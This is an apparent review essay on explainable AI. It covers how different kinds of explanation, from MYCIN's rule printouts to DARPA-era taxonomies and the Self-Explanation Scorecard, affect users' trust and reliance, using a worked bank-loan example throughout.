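# Types of AI explanation and their effects on users' trust and reliance

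## What explanations are for, and how trust differs from reliance

An explanation, in AI research, is anything offered to help a person understand why an AI system gave a particular output or how the system works. It can be a highlighted patch on an X-ray, a similar past case, a warning about where the system tends to fail, or a paragraph of reasons from a chatbot. Whether it succeeds depends on who reads it and what they have to do next. The field that builds and tests explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It draws on computer science, psychology, and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

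Take a bank that uses a model, a program fitted to records of past loans, to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The system recommends refusal whenever the estimate is above 0.40, and a loan officer makes the final decision. One applicant has a low income and large debts, and the estimate comes out at 0.75. To see what drove that number, an analyst can feed the model altered versions of the application, with a typical income, a typical debt or both:

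| | Typical debt | Applicant's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Applicant's income | 0.35 | 0.75 |

High debt alone raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50, which is enough for a refusal, while low income alone raises it only to 0.35, which is too low for one. Together they raise it by 0.55, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.30 and 0.15). That extra 0.10 appears only when both are present, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either one.

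With two inputs, anyone can fill in the whole table, but with thirty, there are more than a billion combinations of typical and actual values. That is one reason why systems that learn from data are hard to understand. Another is that nobody writes their rules by hand. A programmer who writes a lending rule can point to the line that caused a refusal, whereas a learned model is produced by adjusting the many numbers in a formula until its outputs fit what past borrowers did. If the formula is simple, people can still read the result. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long research review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), gives the example of logistic regression, which attaches one weight to each input and which a decision maker can understand and defend to executives. A deep neural network passes the inputs through many layers of intermediate quantities shaped by training, and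 a loan officer may not have a word for any of them. Mueller and colleagues point out that many developers do not understand how their own systems work either.

### What the expert systems offered

Explanation looked easier in the 1970s and 1980s, because expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice, ran on rules written by people and could print those rules. The best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

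MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders' own history, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule in use, and the group then realised that an English translation might be useful to physicians. In later versions, when the program requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that required it and which of the rule's conditions were settled or still open. Typing WHY again showed the next higher goal. A second command, HOW, showed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that, as long as the rules adequately showed why the program had acted, "an explanation can simply entail printing each rule or its free-text translation."

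MYCIN's rules often left out the reasons behind them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey described an attempt to teach medical students with these rules, in which the printed explanations helped surprisingly little. One rule forbade tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight, but did not mention that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Without that reason, someone can obey or ignore the rule but can't judge when to make an exception, such as when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

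Some questions had no medical answer. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them, so that order was often the only reason it asked one question before another. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982), Wallis and Shortliffe found that MYCIN could recommend two antibiotics together against a serious infection without mentioning that the drugs reinforce each other, which an expert would know but a novice would need to hear. Its replies also didn't change with the person asking. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on the next generation of such systems, called the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a summary of a program's inner steps is enough to explain its advice. Clancey later recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and needing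 more than a decade to see that the label was wrong because the printout held only the group's representations of what three doctors knew.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the sample was not typical of doctors, although ratings of the demands did not differ noticeably between subgroups. A survey of preferences also can't show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

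MYCIN's explanations don't fully account for its fate. Mueller and colleagues list practical obstacles too. Clinics and wards had no computer terminals, someone had to enter the patient's data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes. Expert systems in general fell out of favour, and research on explaining them also shrank, in what the same review calls an "explainability winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Then machine learning spread, and the problem of explanation returned in a harder form because there were no longer any hand-written rules to print.

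### DARPA's programme and the word "appropriately"

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence from May 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the goal was to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces for them. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, according to Clancey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

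Gunning and Aha list questions that a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The first needs a local explanation, an account of why the system gave one particular output. A loan applicant, for example, might be told that debt raised the estimate more than income did. MYCIN's answers to WHY were also local. The other two questions need a global explanation, an account of how the system works in general, such as which inputs it uses and for which kinds of borrower its estimates tend to be wrong. Local explanations don't amount to a global one unless the reader does a lot of work to combine them, and Mueller and colleagues stress that the two kinds carry different information. A person needs some global information to form a mental model, an understanding of how the system works, when it works and how it fails.

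One goal of explanation shifted from increasing users' trust to making that trust appropriate. MYCIN's builders wanted explanations for several reasons, including debugging and education, but also acceptance and persuasion. Wallis and Shortliffe hoped that a good explanation might persuade users that unexpected advice was sound. Such persuasion is useful when the advice is sound but harmful when it isn't, and measuring success by trust gained will not reveal the harm. Appropriate trust can require an explanation to make people more doubtful. Yet Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, still describe it as a common assumption that explaining a system makes people trust it more.

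### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A loan officer who already knew which applicants would repay, or who had nothing to lose from a bad loan, would not need to trust a model that predicts repayment. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice.

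Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, which shapes the intention to use the system or not, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but not have time. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system, whatever they think of it.

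Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about where they turn for help. The students had high trust in their teaching assistants, who knew the subject and had taught it before, but avoided relying on them for help. One did not want to bother them, and others feared looking incompetent. The pattern was reversed with AI. One student called it "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

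Eight people describing their own habits can show that trust and reliance sometimes separate, but not how often. A poll suggests that the second pattern, at least, is common. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 US adults from March 2026, in which 51 percent used AI tools for research and 21 percent trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always. Even if every one of the trusting people was also a user, that leaves 30 percent who do research with AI and don't generally trust it. (Some of them presumably check what they find, so use here is not quite the same as reliance.)

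The difference between trust and reliance complicates both the design of explanations and the interpretation of experiments. Pal and colleagues argue that if students rely on a chatbot because it is available at night and does not judge them, an explanation that corrects their opinion of its accuracy may not change their habits. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly infer that people will rely on a system, and that those who only observe behaviour may wrongly infer that people trust it.

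People relied too much or too little on automation long before modern AI. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Research on AI advice now calls these errors over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) set out both terms in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of recent experiments. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case.

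At the bank, advice to refuse is correct if the applicant would have defaulted, and advice to lend is correct if the applicant repays. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted, but an experimenter can use old loans with known outcomes. An officer over-relies by following the system's advice to refuse someone who would have repaid, and under-relies by overriding that advice and lending to someone who then defaults.

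Having the right amount of trust does not prevent these errors. Suppose the model's advice is correct for 90 applications out of 100, and an officer expects exactly that. The officer's trust is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, but an officer who follows every recommendation will still over-rely on the model in ten cases. Being more suspicious in general does not help either. An officer who rejects ten recommendations at random will, on average, reject one bad one and nine good ones, which reduces the number of correct decisions from 90 to 82. The officer needs a way to tell which ten recommendations are bad.

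An explanation might help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model's advice. Suppose that most of the applicant's debt is a short-term loan that will be repaid next month, when the sale of a house goes through, and that the model has no input for house sales. An officer who learns from the explanation that debt counted for more than income has a reason to set aside the model's estimate of 0.75, because with a typical debt the estimate would be 0.35 and the system would recommend lending. The next applicant may have identical figures but no house to sell. The explanation will be the same, but this time the officer should follow the advice. Which kinds of explanation help a loan officer tell good advice from bad?

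## Hoffman, Mueller and Klein's classification of explanations

In articles and reports from 2017 to 2023, Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, who studied the psychology of explanation for DARPA's programme, developed several overlapping schemes for classifying explanations. The schemes sort explanations by form and content, by the question a user wants answered, and by how much they help the user reason about the system. *Explaining explanation, part 2* (Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, 2017) surveyed experiments on causal reasoning and stressed the variety of its forms and purposes. *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"* (Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, 2018) added an analysis of naturally occurring explanations of computer systems.

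### Explaining as something people do

In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues argue that a text or picture is an explanation only if it helps a particular person. They call the material itself a candidate explanation. Whether it helps depends on the material, on the person's knowledge, beliefs and goals, and on the situation and its immediate demands. Most researchers use "explanation" more loosely, for any such material a system offers.

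Learning that debt counted for more than income helps an officer who knows about the house sale, but it doesn't tell an applicant how much debt to pay off before trying again. The same view accounts for plain descriptions that turn out to explain something, though nobody wrote them to. A programmer can use a list of the model's inputs as documentation, while an officer who notices that the list omits house sales learns where the model is likely to go wrong.

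Users also do much of the explaining themselves, by trying to work out how the system behaves from whatever material they are given. The group calls this self-explanation. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) criticise what they call the "spoon feeding" paradigm, in which designers deliver an explanation and assume that the user will absorb it. Whatever explanation users receive, they try to make sense of both it and the system.

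Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to describe this effort. Peirce introduced the term abduction for reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would account for it. Someone notices a surprising event, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible they are and settles on one, but keeps it only until further experience contradicts it. For example, if the system recommends refusing a customer of twenty years with a steady job, the officer might suspect a typing error in the debt field, a model that ignores loyalty, or debts so large that they outweigh everything else. If the debt field is correct and the officer remembers two other refusals of people with large debts, the officer settles on the third explanation, at least until the system approves someone who owes even more.

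Most of the evidence that self-explanation works comes from research on learning. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) cite studies going back to 1989 in which learners who explained material to themselves understood it better, whether or not an instructor had asked them to. They also cite research showing that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to explain what they understand can correct this. It is reasonable to expect something similar from people who use AI. But a student usually has a teacher or a textbook to correct a wrong idea, while a loan officer with a wrong theory of the lending model may keep it for years, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

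A 2012 experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, which comes closer to AI, gives mixed support for learning by exploration. People corrected a music recommender by giving it feedback on songs. Mueller and colleagues report that those given fuller explanations at the start were no better at correcting its reasoning, and suggest that the most effective participants learned by using it. But the fuller explanations led to sounder mental models, and the people whose mental models improved most adjusted the recommender more efficiently than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people do just as well without help.

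The group recommends that users explore the points where a system starts to fail. *Explaining Explanation, Part 4* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a new use for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. Users could make such alterations themselves to learn which differences affect the network's output. A loan officer could similarly lower the debt figure little by little until the estimate falls below 0.40. However, Mueller and colleagues point out that nobody had yet shown that exploring single cases is enough to give people a global understanding, and that a system that keeps learning will change while users are still studying it.

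### Format, reference and scope

In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues separate an explanation's format (how it is expressed) from its reference (what it is about). Formats include text, diagrams, tables, timelines, logical expressions and heat maps (images coloured to show how much each part counted). References include examples, features (the inputs or parts of inputs that the system uses) and their weights, goals, algorithms, and causes and effects. For example, a sentence or a bar chart can show that debt counted for more than income. A sentence can also be about the applicant's debt, a past borrower or how the bank trained the model.

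Separating format from reference matters for experiments. A researcher who compares a bar chart of weights with a written story about a past borrower has changed both, and can't tell which change caused a difference in the results. The lists don't always keep the two separate. "Abstractions, generalizations" appear among the formats, for example, although they describe content at least as much as form.

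Mueller and colleagues suggest that people need global explanations, of how a system works, while they are learning to use it, and local explanations, of why it did something, once they are working on particular cases. Little research compares the two. Mueller and colleagues (2021) cite a master's thesis by Lamia Alam (2020), which used a simulated medical diagnosis system. Local explanations raised people's immediate satisfaction with the system's decisions, while global ones affected their final judgements of how well they understood it. People often overestimate their understanding, so these judgements are weak evidence that they learned anything.

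The group is ambivalent about the distinction between local and global explanations. Hoffman (2019), in *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, listed the field's focus on local explanation among his concerns. But *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a later article from the group, calls the distinction "seductive" because real explanations mix the two. People who describe how a complex system works usually give examples, and the reason for a single decision also hints at how the whole system works. An officer who learns that one applicant would have passed with a typical debt learns something about both that applicant and how the model treats debt.

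The group uses the word "justification" in several ways. In the 2019 review, it can mean the designers' reasons for building a system as they did, or an argument for a particular decision. The 2021 paper notes that some people use it for any local explanation. The bank's developers could justify their model by pointing out that it made the fewest errors on old loans. An officer could justify a refusal by arguing that people with such large debts often default. Neither statement describes what led the model to its estimate.

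An argument that the output is right can be true and convincing even when it is unrelated to how the model produced that output. If the estimate of 0.75 had come mostly from the applicant's postcode, people with large debts would still often default, and the officer might accept the refusal for that reason. Mueller and colleagues warn that justification can put persuasion ahead of knowledge. MYCIN's tetracycline rule, by contrast, correctly described what the program did but left out the medical reason.

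### The questions that trigger an explanation

Another way to classify explanations is by the questions they answer. Mueller and colleagues call these questions triggers and match ten of them to the user's goals. Hoffman and colleagues give nearly the same list in their paper on metrics. The bank examples are illustrations.

| Trigger | The user's goal | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | To do the main task | How to enter an application |
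| How does it work? | To understand the system in general | How the model learns from past loans |
| What did it just do? | To understand one decision | Why the estimate is 0.75 |
| What does it achieve? | To know its functions and uses | Whether it also suggests an interest rate |
| What will it do next? | To predict it, and so to trust and rely on it | Whether it will refuse the next indebted applicant |
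| How much effort will this take? | To work effectively | How long it takes to check a recommendation |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | To stay in control and avoid mistakes | How to override a refusal |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | To work around errors | Which applications to examine by hand |
| What would it have done if x were different? | To satisfy curiosity and decide whether to trust and rely on it | What the estimate would be with a typical debt |
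| Why didn't it do z? | The same, for one decision | Why it didn't recommend lending |

A complete explanation would have to answer all ten questions, but Mueller and colleagues note that a user may care about only one or two. The questions also differ enough that a user manual can cover how to enter an application or how long a check takes without describing how the model reaches its estimates.

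The list overlaps with the one DARPA used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) gave six user questions. Some, such as "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?", have close counterparts in the group's table, but "When do you succeed?" and "When can I trust you?" do not. In the table, trust is a goal that people pursue by asking other questions, such as what the system will do next. But predicting what a system will do is different from knowing when it is right. An officer may foresee that the model will refuse everyone with large debts and still not know which of those refusals are mistakes.

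A question also doesn't determine whether its answer should be local or global. Hoffman and colleagues match "What would it have done if x were different?" with understanding the system, and "Why didn't it do z?" with understanding a single decision. But in the bank example, the same fact answers both questions. The system didn't recommend lending because the applicant's debt was not typical, and would have recommended it if the debt had been.

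Triggers are also relevant to when a system should explain. According to the 2021 paper by Mueller and colleagues, people normally look for explanations when something surprises them or violates their expectations, but many AI systems give one every time. Alam's thesis offers some support for explaining more selectively. In the simulated diagnosis system, explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Hoffman and colleagues turned some of the triggers into a short checklist where users mark why they want an explanation, to help developers find out what needs explaining.

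However, if a system explains its recommendations only when users ask, they may get no explanation when they are most likely to over-rely on it. A wrong recommendation that looks reasonable doesn't surprise them, so they have little reason to ask about it. If the model refuses an applicant with a low income and large debts, the officer may see nothing odd and never ask the question that would have revealed the house sale.

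### The eight levels of the Self-Explanation Scorecard

The group's most detailed scheme is a ranking of the material that systems offer. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, present it as a way to compare how developers support users' self-explanation. The group had already tried it on projects early in DARPA's programme. The 2021 paper by Mueller and colleagues sets out eight levels, which might look like this at the bank:

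| Level | What the system offers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | "Refuse" and nothing else |
| 2. Features | Signs of what it analysed | Bars showing that debt counted for more than income |
| 3. Successes | Cases it got right | Three past applicants with high estimates who defaulted |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how it works | A manual page: the model learned from past loans, and the system recommends refusal above 0.40 |
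| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weighing behind its choices | With other inputs typical, high debt alone leads to refusal, but low income alone does not |
| 6. Failures | Cases it got wrong | A past borrower with an estimate of 0.75 who repaid in full |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases or conditions | With a typical debt, the estimate would be 0.35 and the advice would be to lend |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for its mistakes | The model overestimates the risk for people who are about to sell a house, because it has no input for house sales |

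Mueller and colleagues think that people learn little about how a system works from features alone, but that features become useful alongside cases the system got right and wrong. For example, three borrowers who defaulted as the system predicted would fit many theories of how it works. All three may have had large debts, but they may also all have been under thirty. A failure can rule out some theories and shows that the system has limits.

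Mechanisms and AI reasoning are easy to confuse. A description of mechanisms covers the system's general make-up and usually comes with the first instructions. An explanation of AI reasoning shows how the system weighs different pieces of information when it makes a choice, for example through a set of decision rules.

Comparisons include counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, and analogies between cases. Diagnoses give the reasons for the system's failures, not just a list of them. This level also includes tools that let users alter the inputs, make the system fail and infer the cause themselves.

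In the 2021 paper, Mueller and colleagues order the levels roughly by the complexity of the reasoning that each kind of material supports. They suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, but they do not assert that a higher level will work better in any given case. They suggest that diagnoses of failures might be the most powerful kind.

The loan case shows why the caution is necessary. An officer who has heard about the house sale needs only the bars at level 2 to suspect that the estimate is too high, and the counterfactual at level 7 to see that the advice would change. The bars would not help an officer who never thought to ask about houses, but that officer could learn what to ask from the diagnosis at level 8. The Scorecard level a system needs to reach depends on what its user already knows, as one would expect from the group's account of explanation.

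The argument for the order is mostly by analogy. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* cites experiments from the 1970s in which people remembered material better after thinking about its meaning than after attending to its surface features. It also cites decades of research on intelligent tutoring systems (programs that adapt their teaching to the student), which found that learners need to compare cases and connect scattered facts. These findings are a reason to doubt that a heat map is enough, but they don't show that a list of failures is more useful than a decision rule.

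### What changed when the group scored real systems

The order had changed by 2023, when *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* listed seven levels above an unnumbered null level: surface features, successes, failures, AI reasoning, diagnosis of failures, exploration and interactive adaptation. Failures now rank below AI reasoning because, like successes, they give only hints. They still rank above successes because they let users reject a wrong hypothesis. Exploration, which covers counterfactuals and tools for changing the inputs, now ranks above diagnosis. The new top level, interactive adaptation, requires the system and the user to learn from each other. At the bank, an officer might tell the system that a debt is about to be repaid, and the system would improve both its model and its later explanations.

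The article no longer gives mechanisms a level and instead assigns descriptions of how a system works to the initial instructions. It also drops the assumption that a system at one level must offer everything from the levels below. For instance, a system can offer a counterfactual without any examples of failure.

The group developed the new version partly by scoring published systems. A search found 165 articles, of which 33 described AI systems and showed explanations the systems had generated. These articles covered 34 systems. Two raters using the original Scorecard agreed on only about half of the systems. After discussion, they agreed on 70 percent. A third rater then joined, and the group rewrote several definitions. Agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 70 and 87 percent, then to 100 percent after more discussion. The final figure is limited evidence that the Scorecard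 is reliable, because the raters settled their disagreements through discussion and changed the definitions as they went. A fair test would need new raters, new systems and fixed definitions.

The raters placed nine systems at features, three at successes, two at failures, six at AI reasoning, none at diagnosis, twelve at exploration and two at interactive adaptation. The article's conclusion mentions eleven reports at the top two levels, but the individual scores put fourteen systems from thirteen reports there. Diagnosis has no systems partly because the raters gave each system the highest level that any part of it reached. One tool for studying self-driving cars explained why accidents had happened, but the raters placed it at exploration because it also let users change the inputs.

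Several of the scores are hard to reconcile. Hind and colleagues' system called a loan application good if it had at least 23 satisfactory trades, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and a "net fraction of revolving burden" below 63. The raters categorized this explanation as AI reasoning. Another system, which sorted drawings of shapes, explained that an image belonged to class 4 because one object was a disc, another was a square, and a disc was above the ellipse. The raters categorized this explanation as features, although it also gives conditions for belonging to a class.

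Counterfactuals were also scored inconsistently. A loan system by Russell told an applicant with an income of $30,000 that an income of $45,000 would have led to an offer, and the raters scored it as exploration. An intensive-care system listed the conditions under which it would have predicted shock. The article itself calls these conditions counterfactual, but the raters scored the system as AI reasoning. Two image-search tools have almost the same description, including the cats, tables and carrots they recognise and the feedback users give on the results, but the raters scored one as exploration and the other as interactive adaptation.

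The exploration level has become very broad, so three quite different systems have the same score. In Russell's system, the applicant receives a finished sentence and explores nothing. Another system lets the user change a patient's measurements and see how the predicted risk changes. The third has a slider that mainly makes the written explanation longer or shorter.

Other material has no obvious place in the classification. In one experiment, people ran a lemonade stand in a computer game with advice from an algorithm. Some read a description of the type and amount of data behind the advice, and others saw a confidence rating such as "90 percent certainty". The raters assigned the whole system to the features level. The description would have fitted the mechanisms level in the earlier version of the classification, but neither version has a separate level for confidence ratings. This omission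 is important for a loan officer, because a rating that was high for good advice and low for bad advice would directly help the officer decide whether to follow it.

The Scorecard also doesn't account for whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what led the model to its output. One of the systems at the AI reasoning level produced sentences giving reasons for a computer player's moves in the video game *Frogger*, but *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* acknowledges that those sentences did not describe how the player worked. On the Scorecard, a made-up reason for refusing a loan could rank above an accurate chart of the inputs. The group lists accuracy separately, as one of the qualities of a good explanation, but Mueller and colleagues allow that an inaccurate explanation sometimes works better for some users and purposes.

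The Scorecard is also in tension with the claim that being an explanation is not a property of statements or pictures. The raters scored systems from published articles, with no users present, and the levels are the same for every audience. The rule about the net fraction of revolving burden may be clear to a credit analyst and incomprehensible to an applicant, but it counts as AI reasoning for both. The Scorecard therefore ranks candidate explanations. That can still help developers, who have to decide what to build before they can watch anyone use it, and Mueller and colleagues recommend the Scorecard mainly for that purpose.

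Researchers don't yet know whether a higher level leads to better understanding or better decisions. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* suggests that experimenters vary the level to test whether it affects people's satisfaction, trust and mental models. Of the 165 articles in the original search, only 11 discussed experiments that tested how people performed with an explainable system.

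## Other ways of classifying interpretability

Researchers outside Hoffman's group sort explanations by how a method produces them, by the question they answer, or by whether people without technical training can read them. These schemes all classify work on interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but the same explanation can have a different label in each.

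SHAP is a widely used method that divides a model's output among its inputs. For the loan applicant whose estimate is 0.75, compared with 0.20 for a typical applicant, a SHAP chart would have bars of 0.35 for debt and 0.20 for income. The chart belongs at the features level of the Scorecard.

### How a method produces the explanation

Technical surveys mostly classify methods. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) draws on more than 70 earlier surveys to build one scheme. It separates models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation after the output. If the bank used a short decision tree, an officer could follow an application down its branches and would need no separate explanation. A bank with a deep network needs a post-hoc method, unless it trained the network to output an explanation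 with each estimate.

Methods also differ in the access they require. A model-specific method needs the model's internals, but a model-agnostic one needs only inputs and outputs, so the bank could use it on a model whose vendor keeps the code secret. The scheme also separates local from global explanations and groups methods by their output, such as examples, rules or scores for the importance of each input. The SHAP chart is post hoc, model-agnostic and local, and its output is feature importance.

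These distinctions are independent of each other but easy to confuse. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (Emamirad, Omran and colleagues, 2023) equates local explanations with model-specific methods and global explanations with model-agnostic ones. SHAP is a counterexample, because it explains one output at a time and works on any model.

Surveys also disagree about whether counterfactual explanations are local. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) counts them as local because people usually want a counterfactual explanation after seeing a particular prediction. It notes that other surveys keep them separate because they don't directly explain that prediction. The meaning of "counterfactual" varies too. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) calls a similar case with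 a different output "contrastive" and keeps "counterfactual" for reasoning with an explicit causal model.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts explanations of deep networks by what they explain. An explanation of processing gives the reason an input led to an output, like a record of the steps a program ran. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. The paper adds a third category, explanation-producing systems, which engineers design to be easier to explain, for instance by training them to write a "because" sentence.

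ResNet, an image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, performs about ten billion operations on a single picture, so any readable account of its processing has to leave out nearly all of them. LIME, which has much the same purpose as SHAP, produces a simpler account by altering an input many times and fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs. Gilpin and colleagues classify LIME as an explanation of processing, and the SHAP chart would belong in that category too.

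Neither scheme takes the reader into account. Schwalbe and Finzel exclude the explanation recipient's background from their scope, so the SHAP chart has the same label whether or not the officer knows about the house sale. Gilpin and colleagues' categories also have no obvious place for a list of borrowers whom the model misjudged, since it describes neither the network's processing nor its representations.

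### What the user wants to know

Lim and Dey collected questions from people online to develop a list of question types for context-aware systems, such as apps that respond to what a user is doing. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies the list to machine learning in general. Users may want to know what the inputs were, what the system can output and how certain it is. They may also ask why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what it would do with different inputs, and how to get a different result. Lim and colleagues add "when" questions, which are answered with typical or similar cases.

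On this list, a feature attribution (a score for how much each input contributed to an output) answers "why". Lim and colleagues consider it a poor guide to getting a different result, and the SHAP chart illustrates the problem. Someone who wants to know the estimate for a typical income might subtract the income bar from 0.75 and expect 0.55, but the model would give 0.50. The estimates differ because a typical income removes all of the extra 0.10 that appears only when income and debt are both unfavourable, while the chart assigns half of that 0.10 to debt.

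Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a longer list of questions by working out which ones existing methods could answer, and discussed it with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Its nine categories include the system's performance and "how to still be this", meaning what could change without altering the output. They match local feature importance with "why" alone, while Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, match it with both "why" and "why not". The difference hardly matters at the bank, where the system has only two possible recommendations, so explaining why it recommended refusing a loan also explains why it didn't recommend approving it. But if a medical system chooses among ten diagnoses, a feature-importance chart for the one it chose may not show why it rejected the one the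 doctor had in mind.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the remaining 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 as too specific to a product and sorted the other 24 into five new forms. The gaps exist partly because the categories started from what existing methods could do.

"Why" can also be ambiguous. One practitioner who worked on a supply-chain tool explained that its users need to know why the system expects a late delivery, because they can't do anything about bad weather but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. These users are asking about the world, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The SHAP chart can correctly report that debt raised the estimate, but that doesn't establish that paying off the debt would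 make this applicant more likely to repay.

Like the Scorecard, lists of questions don't record whether an answer is faithful.

### What lay people can read

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, begins with what people can understand without technical knowledge. The researchers searched the literature for forms of explanation and kept twelve. Three use features, three use examples, two use rules, and the other four give background on the input, output, dataset and performance. The researchers put the forms on cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education, and 32 lay people selected and sorted the cards.

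In this framework, the SHAP chart is a feature attribution. Jin and colleagues say this form is easy to understand and suitable for checking a decision, but warn that it can encourage confirmation bias and give an "illusion of causality". They suggest two related forms for people who want to change the outcome. Feature shape is a curve showing how the output changes with one input, which an applicant could use to see how much debt to pay off. Feature interaction shows the joint effect of several inputs, so it would show the extra 0.10 that the SHAP chart doesn't.

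EUCA covers only predictive tasks, such as classification, not open-ended chatbots. It deliberately excludes explanations that require knowledge of neurons or layers. The 32 participants were all lay people, so an experienced loan officer might prefer other forms of explanation.

### How the schemes match the Scorecard

The table gives the closest counterparts to the Scorecard's 2021 levels, except the null level. The columns cover, in order, Schwalbe and Finzel, Gilpin and colleagues, the two lists of questions, and EUCA. The matches are approximate, and a dash means there is no close counterpart.

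| Scorecard level | By method | By what it explains | By question | By form lay people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Feature importance | Processing | Why | Feature attribution |
| Successes | Similar examples, prototypes | — | Why, when | Similar example, typical example |
| Mechanisms | — | — | How, inputs, outputs | Dataset, input, output |
| AI reasoning | Rules, decision trees | Processing | How, why, why not, what if | Decision rules, decision tree |
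| Failures | — | — | Performance (in part) | Performance (in part) |
| Comparisons | Counterfactual examples | — | Why not, what if, how to get a different result | Counterfactual example, feature shape, feature interaction |
| Diagnoses of failures | — | — | — | — |
| No level | Uncertainty, inner representation | Representation | Certainty | Certainty (as part of the output) |

The two rows about failure have the fewest entries, and none of these schemes has a category for diagnoses of failures. An officer can learn from performance figures that the model is wrong in one case out of ten, but not what those cases look like. EUCA sorts examples by their features and by what the model predicted for them, regardless of whether the prediction was correct. An officer who asks for similar cases might therefore see three borrowers who defaulted as predicted, but not the one who was predicted to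 default and repaid in full.

### Where mechanistic interpretability fits

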